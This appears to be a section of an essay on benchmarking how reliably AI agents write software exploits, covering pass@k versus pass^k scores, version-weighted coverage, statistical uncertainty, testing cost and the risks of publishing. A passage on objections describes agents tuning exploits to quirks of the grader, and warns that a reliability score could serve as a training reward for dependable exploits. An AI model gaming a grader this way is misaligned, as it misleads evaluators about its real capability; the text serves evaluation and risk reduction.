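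Suppose one agent writes exploits that each work half the time, while half of another agent's exploits always work and the rest never do. Both agents have an average reliability of 50%. With three runs of each exploit, the first agent scores 87.5% on pass@3 (at least one run succeeds) and 12.5% on pass^3 (all three succeed), while the second scores 50% on both. A small gap between the two scores means that most exploits work either every time or never, and a large gap means that many work only some of the time.

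The tester has to calculate the scores for each exploit before averaging them. Averaging first can be misleading, as the results in *Humanity's First Exam* show. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. If their errors had been spread evenly, they would have got all 16 answers in a family right (four tries at each of four questions) about 61% of the time. They did so 85.8% of the time on average, because their errors were concentrated in a few families.

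The tester can calculate both scores from the same runs by checking every possible group of k runs. For an exploit that succeeded in nine of ten runs, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 70%. For one that succeeded in three of ten, 85 of the 120 groups contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 71%. Two of Shehada and Qian's exploits could therefore get almost the same score under different measures, although one is three times as reliable as the other. Testers who publish a score need to state which measure they used and the value of k.

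Consistency can also be measured separately from success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores zero, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 100%. This makes sense for a company that wants predictable software, but it would be misleading on its own for exploits, because an exploit that never works would get a perfect score.

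### Weighting versions by how common they are

To estimate how much of the installed base an exploit threatens, a tester can multiply its reliability on each version by that version's share of machines and add up the results. If three versions have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the exploit's reliabilities on them are 90%, 60% and 0%, its coverage score is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.63

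or 63%. This is the chance that one run succeeds against a machine chosen at random.

An exploit that works 63% of the time on every version gets the same score, but it poses a different threat:

| | Share | Uneven exploit | Even exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| Version B | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Version C | 20% | 0% | 63% |
| Coverage score, one run | | 63% | 63% |
| Coverage score, up to three safe tries | | 78% | 95% |

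With safe retries, the even exploit eventually gets into nearly every machine, while the uneven one can never get into more than 80% of them. But an attacker who can identify versions might prefer the uneven exploit, because it works 90% of the time against version A. The score also doesn't show that owners of version C are safe from the uneven exploit until somebody adapts it.

The score can also change while the exploit stays the same. If users move to newer versions until the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the uneven exploit's score drops to 36%, so a coverage score needs a date. It also needs a clearly defined population, because if 60% of all machines already have the fix, an exploit that covers 63% of vulnerable machines covers only about 25% of all machines. For a bank whose computers all run version A, the relevant figure is the 90% for that version rather than the average.

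A single percentage makes the result look more precise than it is. If each of the three reliabilities came from ten runs, chance alone could move the 63% by about 13 points in either direction. That margin doesn't include the possibility that the exploit sometimes works on version C, since ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

Crashes need a separate score because an exploit that fails harmlessly on version C gets the same coverage score as one that crashes every machine running that version. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious failures.

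### Objections

Running each exploit repeatedly would need only modest machine time. Running each of Mythos Preview's 157 successful *ExploitGym* exploits 30 times would take 4,710 runs. If a run takes two minutes, including the restart, 20 machines could finish in about eight hours. Testing every combination of four versions and two load levels would take the same machines about two and a half days.

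Building and checking the extra versions would probably cost more than the runs. Testers can save money by starting with ten runs per combination and adding more only where the result is unclear, under a rule they set in advance. They could also test a random sample of a model's exploits. If the aim is to judge the model, running 30 exploits ten times each is usually better than running ten exploits 30 times each, which takes the same number of runs.

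Phones and other physical devices are harder to test on, because a person may have to reset them by hand. A reasonable compromise is to do most runs on virtual devices and repeat a small sample on real ones. This would reveal cases like the Android exploit that worked perfectly on the virtual phone but failed on the Pixel 9. For race conditions, there may be no good substitute for the real device.

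Versions also go out of date, but replacing them makes it hard to compare new models with old ones. Google handled a similar problem in kernelCTF by updating its main target often but keeping the hardened one on the same kernel for much longer, so that researchers had more known flaws to try on it. A benchmark could likewise use one fixed set of versions to compare models and one changing set to estimate current risk. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time for much the same reason.

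Agents may tune their exploits to the grader. Some tuning does no harm, because an agent that makes its exploit work under many kinds of load has made it more reliable. Tuning is a problem when the exploit depends on something peculiar to the test, such as the number of processors in the grading machine. Held-out versions of the test catch some of this, as long as the agent gets no feedback from them. Kelly and colleagues kept all but 112 of their 544 questions private. Limiting the number of submissions, which ExploitBench doesn't do, would help too. Neither measure is foolproof, and a held-out version is no longer really held out once its results influence how developers train the next model.

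The most serious objection to a reliability benchmark is that it could make attacks easier, because developers could use the score as a training reward. Milletarì and Kundu describe the effect of such training on a small open model doing office tasks such as banking support. The model's average success rate in banking support rose from 48% to 62%, but the share of all tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts barely changed. It had mostly become more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes. The same kind of training could turn a model that writes fragile exploits into one that writes dependable ones.

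Publishing the exploits would also be risky. Google requires kernelCTF entrants to publish theirs and recommends waiting 30 days after the flaw becomes public, but fixes can take months to reach Pixel phones. Two of the flaws that Shehada and Qian's agent exploited were still unfixed on those phones in mid-September 2026, although people had been discussing their relevance to mobile devices since July. An exploit that a benchmark had shown to be reliable on many versions would be especially useful to criminals before a fix arrived.

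Testers can reduce these risks by publishing success rates and keeping the exploits, crash logs and held-out versions private. They can also measure exploits that a model has already written for another test, which creates no new exploits to steal. Adaptation tests create new exploits, so they need tighter security and might be best limited to software that hardly anyone still uses. These precautions don't stop a developer from building a private version of the benchmark and training on it. But developers who want dependable exploits can already run them repeatedly and reward the ones that work, so publishing the method would help them little.
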